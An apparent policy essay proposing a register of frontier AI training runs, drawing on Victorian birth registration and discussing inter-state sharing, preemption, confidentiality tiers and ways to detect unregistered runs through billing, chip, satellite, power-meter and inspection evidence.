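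New York's law supports the claim that no new legislation is necessary, at least for some documents. It lets the state's AI office, DIGIT, send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to "other governmental entities". The office can weigh the severity of an incident, the need for coordination and the risk to trade secrets. The contacts a large developer names in its disclosure statement must also take inquiries from other government bodies, so an official in Ohio, for example, would know whom to call.

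The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state regulators, runs two systems that could count as a shared financial platform. In the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), a mortgage lender or money-transfer company keeps one record and submits it to each state where it needs a licence. The company has the same number in every state, but each state makes its own licensing decision. The public can look up part of the record for free. The State Examination System lets examiners from different states work together on one inspection of a company and exchange documents with it. In a similar arrangement for AI, a developer would file its report with New York, DIGIT would place it in the shared system, and authorised officials elsewhere could read it there.

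Using such a platform would save years of building and arguing over a new one, and its single company number is close to what a register of runs needs. But its users are financial regulators, so the emergency management agencies that receive AI reports in California and Illinois would need access and an agreement on how to use it. A 2008 federal law preserves the confidentiality of mortgage filings that regulators share through NMLS, but Congress did not write it with AI reports in mind.

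Confidentiality is a problem on any platform. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public-records law, but it cannot exempt them from another state's. A journalist might therefore obtain from another state a report that New York would refuse to release. The bill also appears to cite the wrong section. Its exemption for risk assessments that the office keeps refers to section 1421, but developers submit the summaries under section 1422. States should settle such points in a written agreement before they exchange anything sensitive.

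The sharing power is also discretionary and limited to the two kinds of document, which do not include disclosure statements or notices of training runs. DIGIT may send nothing, whereas an English registrar had to send a copy every quarter. Narayan's proposal is a promising way to move safety reports between states, but a register of runs would need a duty to send every entry.

### The European Union's single recipient

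The EU avoids most of the matching because developers notify the Commission directly, once for each very large model, so it does not have to reconcile reports from 27 countries. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, a national authority can ask the Commission's AI Office for help if it is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model. The AI Office then has thirty days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

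This is the better design for a government that has the power to adopt it, because there are so few runs. Its weakness is that the Commission at first relies only on the developer's account of each model. With separate reports from the places where the chips are, officials could compare that account with another source. The Commission could get much the same benefit by asking compute providers for their records.

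### The dispute over federal preemption

American states may lose the power to set up registers. Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that displaces state AI laws. The main attempts to displace them have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

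The first was Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a statement that federal rules impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

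The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that supports state regulation, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to do this. Its argument about the president is strong, since an executive order is not a statute. The FTC's theory is harder to judge because no court has ruled on it. Colorado's law might have provided a test, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, so federal pressure may weaken state laws even without a court victory.

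Congress could settle the question. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The pair's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary that instead calls for "floor preemption", which would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the prospects of floor preemption there.

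Supporters of one national rule say that state laws create needless friction. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) made that case against New York's law in January, but the state amended the law two months later to bring it closer to California's. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the two states had largely converged and that developers did not yet face the heavy extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. Illinois has since adopted much the same thresholds, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds shared priorities in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. For frontier models, Carnegie's argument is the stronger one so far, but it would be weaker if each state designed its own form for training runs.

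The states have also prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that California, New York and Illinois can each recognise a federal standard at least roughly as strict as their own and let developers follow it instead. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. The firm thinks these clauses make courts less likely to find the state laws impliedly preempted.

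The federal government can also change policy without publishing the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not released its framework for AI models. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Without the text, a state official could not tell whether a new register would duplicate federal work.

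### What each outcome means for a register built by the states

If Congress passes nothing, states can set up their own registers, though a court could later strike them down. That would be the worst outcome for a register, because the duty to report could disappear with no federal duty to replace it. States would be safest starting with a short common form and with companies that have staff or chips in the state.

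Under the FRONTIER Act's bar on new obligations, a developer would argue that notice of a training run is a form of risk transparency, which the bill puts out of the states' reach. A state could answer that dates and chip counts contain no assessment of risk. The developer's argument looks a little stronger, because the main reason for collecting them is concern about risk. If federal law only set a floor, the state would have a good chance of keeping its register, since requiring notice of runs seems more protective than not requiring it. However, Broadband Breakfast lists the meaning of "more protective" among the open questions.

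A federal register would be the best outcome, even though it would make most state registers unnecessary. State officials would then mainly need copies. New York's law already requires a developer that reports an incident under a recognised federal standard to send the report to the state and the federal authorities at the same time. A state register created now should include the same rule for training runs, so that it could become a local copy of the national one without new legislation.

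### Three levels of access

The 1836 Act let anyone search the London indexes for a fee, which was twenty shillings for a general search. Searchers saw only the index and had to buy a certified copy for 2s 6d to get the details, but they did not have to give a reason. This suited families who needed proof of age or descent. A register of training runs that sold details of unreleased models on the same terms would mainly attract competitors and thieves.

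McKernon and colleagues want a registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure". They would also require businesses that use a frontier model to verify that it is registered, so at least part of the register has to be public. Three tiers of access would allow both confidentiality and verification.

| Tier | Contents for the example run | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public index | Run identifier, developer, quarter of registration, whether the run is under way, complete or abandoned, and the model's public name after release | Anyone, free of charge |
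| Confidential entry | Responsible officer, exact dates, sites, compute providers, chips, total compute, parent models, hash of the weights | Registry staff, and other officials for a stated purpose |
| Restricted technical annex | Parameters, training tokens, types of data, and the logs behind the compute figure | A few named examiners |

With the public index, a buyer could check that a product was registered, and a journalist could ask why a well-known company had no entries. Researchers could track how many companies were training frontier models. The index would give only the quarter in which a run began, so outsiders could not use it to check a company's promise to delay a run by six weeks. The registrar could use the confidential entry to confirm whether the company had kept the promise, without publishing the date.

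Developers may object that even the index reveals that a run is under way. This is a real drawback, though rivals often know already from hiring, chip orders and gossip. A company with a special reason for secrecy could ask to delay publication. New York's redaction rules are a reasonable model. Under them, a company that removes information from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

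Officials would learn more from the confidential entry. If a developer reported an incident, officials could find the run that produced the model and every registered model derived from it, then warn the other companies concerned. McKernon and colleagues also expect registries to help governments share information quickly across borders after an extreme event. For the example run, officials might tell the Norwegian government that a site in Norway held a copy of the weights.

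The hash should stay confidential, because a public one would let a thief prove to a buyer that stolen weights were genuine. The registrar could check hashes against the register for police or other investigators, and could publish the hash if the developer released the weights.

The technical annex has narrower uses. Examiners could use it to check a disputed compute figure, and the office could see each year how much compute the most capable models had needed, to help it revise the threshold. Hardly anyone else needs to know the number of parameters.

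### Keeping the central copy safe

If the national office held every annex, one break-in would expose details of all the companies, rather than the few registered at a local office. The easiest protection is to leave each annex with the office that received it. The national office could keep a hash of the document, and an examiner who later asked for the annex could use the hash to check whether anyone had changed it.

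Short documents need an extra precaution because their contents can be guessed from the hash. Suppose an annex contained only a compute figure, given to two digits and somewhere between 10^25 and 10^28. A thief with the hash could try all 270 possible figures and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the document before calculating the hash would prevent this, provided the local office kept the number secret.

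If the annexes stay with local offices, some may be less secure, because a small state office may have worse security than a national one. States that lack the staff to protect their annexes should send them to a better-equipped office. Every office should record who opens each entry. New York already requires precautions so that only authorised staff can read reports on internal use.

### Certified copies as evidence

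A certified copy of a birth entry was evidence of the birth itself. A certified copy of a training run's entry should prove less, because the registrar can confirm that a named officer reported 3.1 × 10^26 operations on a particular date, but did not observe the run. A court could treat the copy as proof of what the company reported and let the company's opponent challenge the figure.

Such a copy would still be useful in court. If a customer sued over damage by a model, the entry could show when the developer finished the model and began using it internally. A developer could use its own entry to prove that it had finished training before a new rule took effect. The court could read the confidential details under seal. McKernon and colleagues note that company registers help people bring legal action because they name an agent who can accept court papers. An entry for a training run should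 also name an agent, especially when the developer is foreign.

### A register without the power to stop a run

Officials who learned on 11 January that the example run had begun could not use the register to stop it. If they thought the model would be dangerous, they might watch the work continue for ninety days. Someone who believes that a single run could cause a catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to want a licence instead.

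Singer and colleagues answer a similar worry about California's law by describing an "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may lock in methods that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may expose people to serious harm. Reporting produces some of that evidence in the meantime and lets officials check what companies tell them. Farr's death tables did not treat disease, but they showed doctors which diseases killed the most people and where.

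The reply is convincing for slow problems, such as a threshold that has gone out of date or a company that keeps missing its own safety commitments. It is less convincing for a sudden danger, when officials would need an emergency power from another law. Even with that power, they could act in time only if they knew that the run existed, where it was and whom to call.

A proposed second RAISE Act in New York would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A state could hardly enforce such a limit without a record of how much computing each company used. But a developer that expected its register entry to lead to a limit would have more reason to understate its compute or train elsewhere.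 Putting a separate agency in charge of the limits would reassure developers only if the law also restricted what the registrar could pass on, but New York's present law requires DIGIT to consider sending its reports to the attorney general.

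## Finding training runs that were not registered

A developer that expects trouble from registering a run may not register it, so the registrar needs a way to estimate how many runs are missing. The General Register Office had the same problem with births, and its staff needed evidence from outside the register to learn how many had gone unregistered.

### The first year's shortfall

Registrars entered 74,588 births in the quarter to September 1837, 89,528 in the next, then 113,815, and finally 121,781 in the quarter to June 1838. The actual number of births did not rise by 63% over that year, so the early figures must have been far too low. In his first report, Lister, the Registrar-General, attributed part of the shortfall to timing. Births from before July could not be registered, and parents often reported August and September births only after the quarter had closed. He blamed the rest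 on the novelty of the system, indifference to its benefits, ignorance of its purpose, and "an extensive and stubborn opposition".

William Pare, Birmingham's superintendent registrar, estimated that 340 births in his area went unregistered in the first quarter, when 677 were registered, and 118 in the second, when 905 were registered (The Family Recorder, 2011). On those figures, the unregistered share fell from 33% to 12%.

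For a national estimate, Lister turned to John Finlaison, the actuary of the National Debt Office. Finlaison corrected the old parish figures for missing baptisms and burials, and projected the trends of the previous three decades forward. He expected 550,085 births in the year to June 1838. The register had 399,712, which was 27% fewer. Even at the last quarter's rate, a full year would have added only 487,124. Lister chose an easier comparison, pointing out that this rate was well above the 444,589 baptisms he calculated the parishes would have recorded in a year.

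Death registration was clearly good from the start, but its close match with Finlaison's estimate was luck. Registrars recorded 335,956 deaths in the first year, 12 fewer than the 335,968 he had estimated. That count left out deaths that families reported late. Lister found 2,704 of these among the next quarter's entries, which brought the total to 338,660 and showed that Finlaison's estimate was too low. The estimate was also a five-year average, so one hard winter could have moved the true figure by thousands. And Finlaison sent it in February 1839, seven months after the year had ended, as a revision of a rougher estimate from 1837. A second calculation, which assumed that one person in 45 died each year, gave 340,549 deaths, which left 1,889 missing from the corrected total.

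The register had 4,627 fewer marriages than Finlaison expected, but Lister doubted that many had gone unregistered. Clergymen had told him that couples who misunderstood the new Marriage Act had hurried to marry before it took effect. Developers might similarly rush to start training runs before a registration law took effect, and the first year's count would then be lower than expected even if every developer obeyed the law.

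### How many births went unregistered

The Registrar-General's report for 1872 estimated that 65 in every 1,000 births went unregistered in the 1840s, 29 in the 1850s and 18 in the 1860s. It attributed the remaining gap to the lack of a penalty for parents.

A better-known estimate puts the missing births at about 5% for the whole period. Annal, quoting Collins, credits it to William Farr and dates it to 1837–74. The original estimate is in the Registrar General's report for 1876, under his own name, and covers births up to the end of that year. The calculation assumed a true birth rate of 36 per 1,000 people throughout. That implied about 27.57 million births, but the registers held 26.13 million, so about 1.44 million were missing.

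The estimated share of births that went unregistered depends heavily on the assumed birth rate. It would be 2.5% at 35 births per 1,000 people and 7.8% at 37. Because the estimate uses a single rate for almost forty years, it also cannot show when the gaps occurred.

Later demographic research found a larger gap in the early years. It suggests that roughly 8.6% of births in 1841–45 were not registered, so the registered total should be multiplied by about 1.094. The multiplier falls steadily to 1.0 by 1880, with no sudden change after the 1874 Act. These figures are also very approximate, and may still be too low for the 1840s.

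Demographers can make this kind of estimate without assuming a birth rate, by working backwards from the number of children in a census. Suppose a census finds 850 children of a certain age, and death records suggest that 85% of babies live that long. There must have been about 1,000 births. If the register has 914, the multiplier is 1,000 divided by 914, or 1.094. The method needs a good census and good death records, and both could miss young children.

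The estimates agree that registration became more complete, but differ on how much. Most of the improvement came before Parliament penalised parents for failing to report births, as the report for 1876 acknowledged. This suggests that persistent registrars and growing familiarity with registration account for most of the improvement. It does not prove the penalties were useless, because by the 1860s less than 2% of births were still unregistered, according to the official estimate, which left little room for further improvement. A register of training runs could improve in the same way, though officials could hardly wait forty years for it to become complete.

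### Estimating the missing from two lists

Statisticians can also check a register against a second list of the same events. Suppose developers report 18 training runs in a year, compute providers report 15, and 13 run identifiers appear on both lists.

| | Provider reported | Provider did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reported | 13 | 5 |
| Developer did not report | 2 | Unknown |

The registrar knows of 20 runs. To estimate the unknown number, the registrar can use the providers' list as a test of the developers' list. Developers had reported 13 of the 15 runs that providers knew about, or about 87%. If they reported the same share of all runs, their 18 reports are 87% of the total:

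18 × 15 / 13 = 20.8 runs

About one run is probably missing from both lists. With numbers this small, the margin of error is also about one run, so the true number could easily be none or two. Clerical mistakes can also distort the estimate. If a wrong digit in an identifier hid one of the 13 matches, the registrar would count 21 known runs and estimate a total of 22.5.

The method assumes that being on one list does not change a run's chance of being on the other. This assumption often fails for companies that own their chips, because they file both reports themselves. If such companies carried out five more runs and reported none of them, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 20.8 when the true total was at least 25.

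The Registrar-General's report for 1874 says that many of the unregistered births were no doubt illegitimate. An unmarried mother who avoided the registrar might also have avoided a baptism. Her child would then have been missing from both the register and the parish books, and comparing the two would not have revealed the omission.

The lists can also be linked in the other direction. Under the milder rule based on the burial clause, providers would report only customers without a run identifier, so their list would consist mostly of unregistered runs. If only 3 runs were on both lists instead of 13, the formula would give a total of 90. A registrar who wants to use this method therefore needs providers to report every large job, including those already registered, which is a good reason to require more of providers than the milder rule does.

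Sastry and colleagues discuss reports from developers and from cloud providers, which would supply the two lists, but they do not make the statistical argument.

One missing run among twenty is much more serious for a register than one missing birth among 400,000. The omission mattered to the child, but it made no difference to Farr's death tables or an actuary's prices. A missing training run might be the one that officials most need to know about. If developers register 19 runs of 10^26 operations and leave out one of 10^27, the register covers 95% of the runs but only 66% of the compute. A demographer can correct a total for missing births by multiplying it by 1.094, but a registrar who estimates that 0.8 runs are missing still has to find out which runs they are.

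### Customers and chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes between checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Looking for training runs missing from the register is the second task, and it needs evidence that does not come from the developer.

**Billing records**, which providers already keep, are the best place to start. Chips like those in the example run need about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations at 50% utilisation, or about 69 million at 40%. The registrar could ask about any customer that used more than 50 million chip-hours in a year and had no entry. Many of these customers would have a good explanation, since answering millions of users' questions can take as many chip-hours as training a model. Nobody knows how often such false alarms would occur. The registrar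 would need a legal power to demand the records, which would reveal little about a developer that uses its own chips.

**Chip sales** help with those developers because they show how much computing power a company could have, even if it rents nothing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

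So 22% of the chips had no owner named in public information. That would be enough for about 45 simultaneous runs the size of the example (100,000 chips each), though many of these chips are probably in small clusters doing ordinary work.

A government could do better than Epoch AI because so few firms make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, and that only three firms make the fast memory those processors need. An international registry of chips, which Sastry and colleagues also discuss, could record each sale and transfer. It would depend on governments with authority over the manufacturers, so an American state could not create it alone. Even a perfect registry would show only that a company could have carried out a large run.

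### Finding the data centres

Satellite images can show where the chips are likely to be. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Sites of that size need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket.

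The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, in which software that examined the images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

By this measure, the Texas and Ohio sites in the example run, at about 60 and 30 megawatts, would be easy to find. The Norwegian site, at about 10 megawatts, would be borderline. A site of that size working alone would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. Satellites are therefore a good check on a threshold of 10^26 operations, but if the threshold were 10^25, officials would have to rely more on billing and sales records.

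The largest public search for data centers is far from complete. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that its map covered 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so 15% is one group's progress rather than the most the method could find.

The article also shows that entries on the map rely heavily on inference. For one site, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were operating because the turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the site. State and local laws differ on which construction records the public may see.

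Governments, journalists and researchers can use satellite images of a data centre without its operator's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several, which seems right. An image can help an official find a building that no developer has mentioned, but it cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

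Some data centres burn gas to generate their own electricity, and satellites can measure the pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument to study Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 770,000 chips in July 2026. Its dedicated power plant is about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. As the plant came into use, the satellite recorded emissions rising to levels far higher than the plant's permit implied.

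The study was about air pollution, but it shows how outside evidence can contradict an official record. A registrar could use similar data to check when a site began heavy work. The method covers only sites with their own gas plants, and it can't distinguish training from other heavy use of the chips, which also raises pollution. Officials would also need to share information across state lines, since the chips and the chimneys in this case are in different states.

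### Telling training from other work

An electricity company can see which large customers use almost the same amount of power day and night. Data centres typically do, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Monthly electricity records can therefore help confirm a suspicion, but they cannot identify an AI company by themselves.

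A faster meter can detect the rhythm of training, because the chips use less power each time they exchange corrections to the weights, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed software that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down, described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The software needs at least two readings a second from a meter on the supply to the whole building. In tests on five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs and gave a false alarm on 1% of recordings that contained no training.

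Those recordings were simulated, so the error rates at a real data centre could be quite different. Other equipment with a similar cycle also triggers the detector. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a site with no large training run would set off almost three false alarms a day on average, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Officials should look for a signal that lasts many hours, which a ninety-day run gives them plenty of time to do.

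Measurements closer to the chip have been accurate too. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that its software had not seen. Kimpson and colleagues cite another experiment that reached 98.2% with the chips' built-in sensors. But an official who uses those sensors has to trust the operator's hardware, and fitting an external probe to every chip would be impractical at a site with 60,000 chips.

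A meter on the building's supply is more realistic, because a regulator could add one to an existing site and control it. It would be most useful where the operator says it uses the chips only to answer customers' questions. At a site that trains models every day, the meter would show that training was happening, but not whether it was one registered run or several, or how large each model was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly finds that it is hard to verify that chips are not used for large training runs. It adds that better algorithms and training across several sites make it harder to rule out smaller data centres.

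### Whistleblowers and inspections

An employee can tell the registrar what no instrument can measure, such as the purpose of a run or whether a figure in an entry is false. Koopmanschap and Barten treat whistleblowers as a complement to physical detection, and note that smaller sites have fewer employees who might speak up. A tip can be mistaken or malicious, and the absence of tips proves little. The registrar would need a confidential way to receive tips, and the law would have to protect the people who came forward. Registrars of births also relied on volunteers. The report for 1872 credits part of the fall in missing births to help from "the enlightened part of the public".

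Inspectors can follow up a tip or a satellite image by counting the chips and asking for the logs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes comparing what they find with the data centres' usage reports. It also describes a remote check in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests the chip may be busy with an undeclared run, and the check doesn't show the auditor what the chip is computing.

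An inspection is strong evidence about one site on one day. If inspectors visited 10 of a country's 40 large sites each year, chosen at random, each site would have a one-in-four chance of a visit that year. It would be better to choose most sites where the records don't match and a few at random, so that no operator could be certain of avoiding inspection. Only a government with a legal right of entry could do this, and only within its own borders.

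After finding a run, officials still have to check what the developer says about it. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptographic proof of training and rerunning part of the declared work as two ways to catch a false declaration afterwards. For a rerun, the developer keeps its checkpoints and a record of the training data. An examiner chooses two consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

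Repeating one six-hour interval of the example run would take 8.6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1.2 million. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the examiner would have to allow for small discrepancies. The examiner would also need the developer's data and code, so a few trusted people would have to do the work in a secure place.

A rerun tests only a run the developer has declared, but it can also help to rule out undeclared runs at the same site. The 60,000 chips in Texas have 129.6 million chip-hours in ninety days. If the reruns and the logs confirm that the example run used nearly all of those hours, the chips had no time for a second large run.
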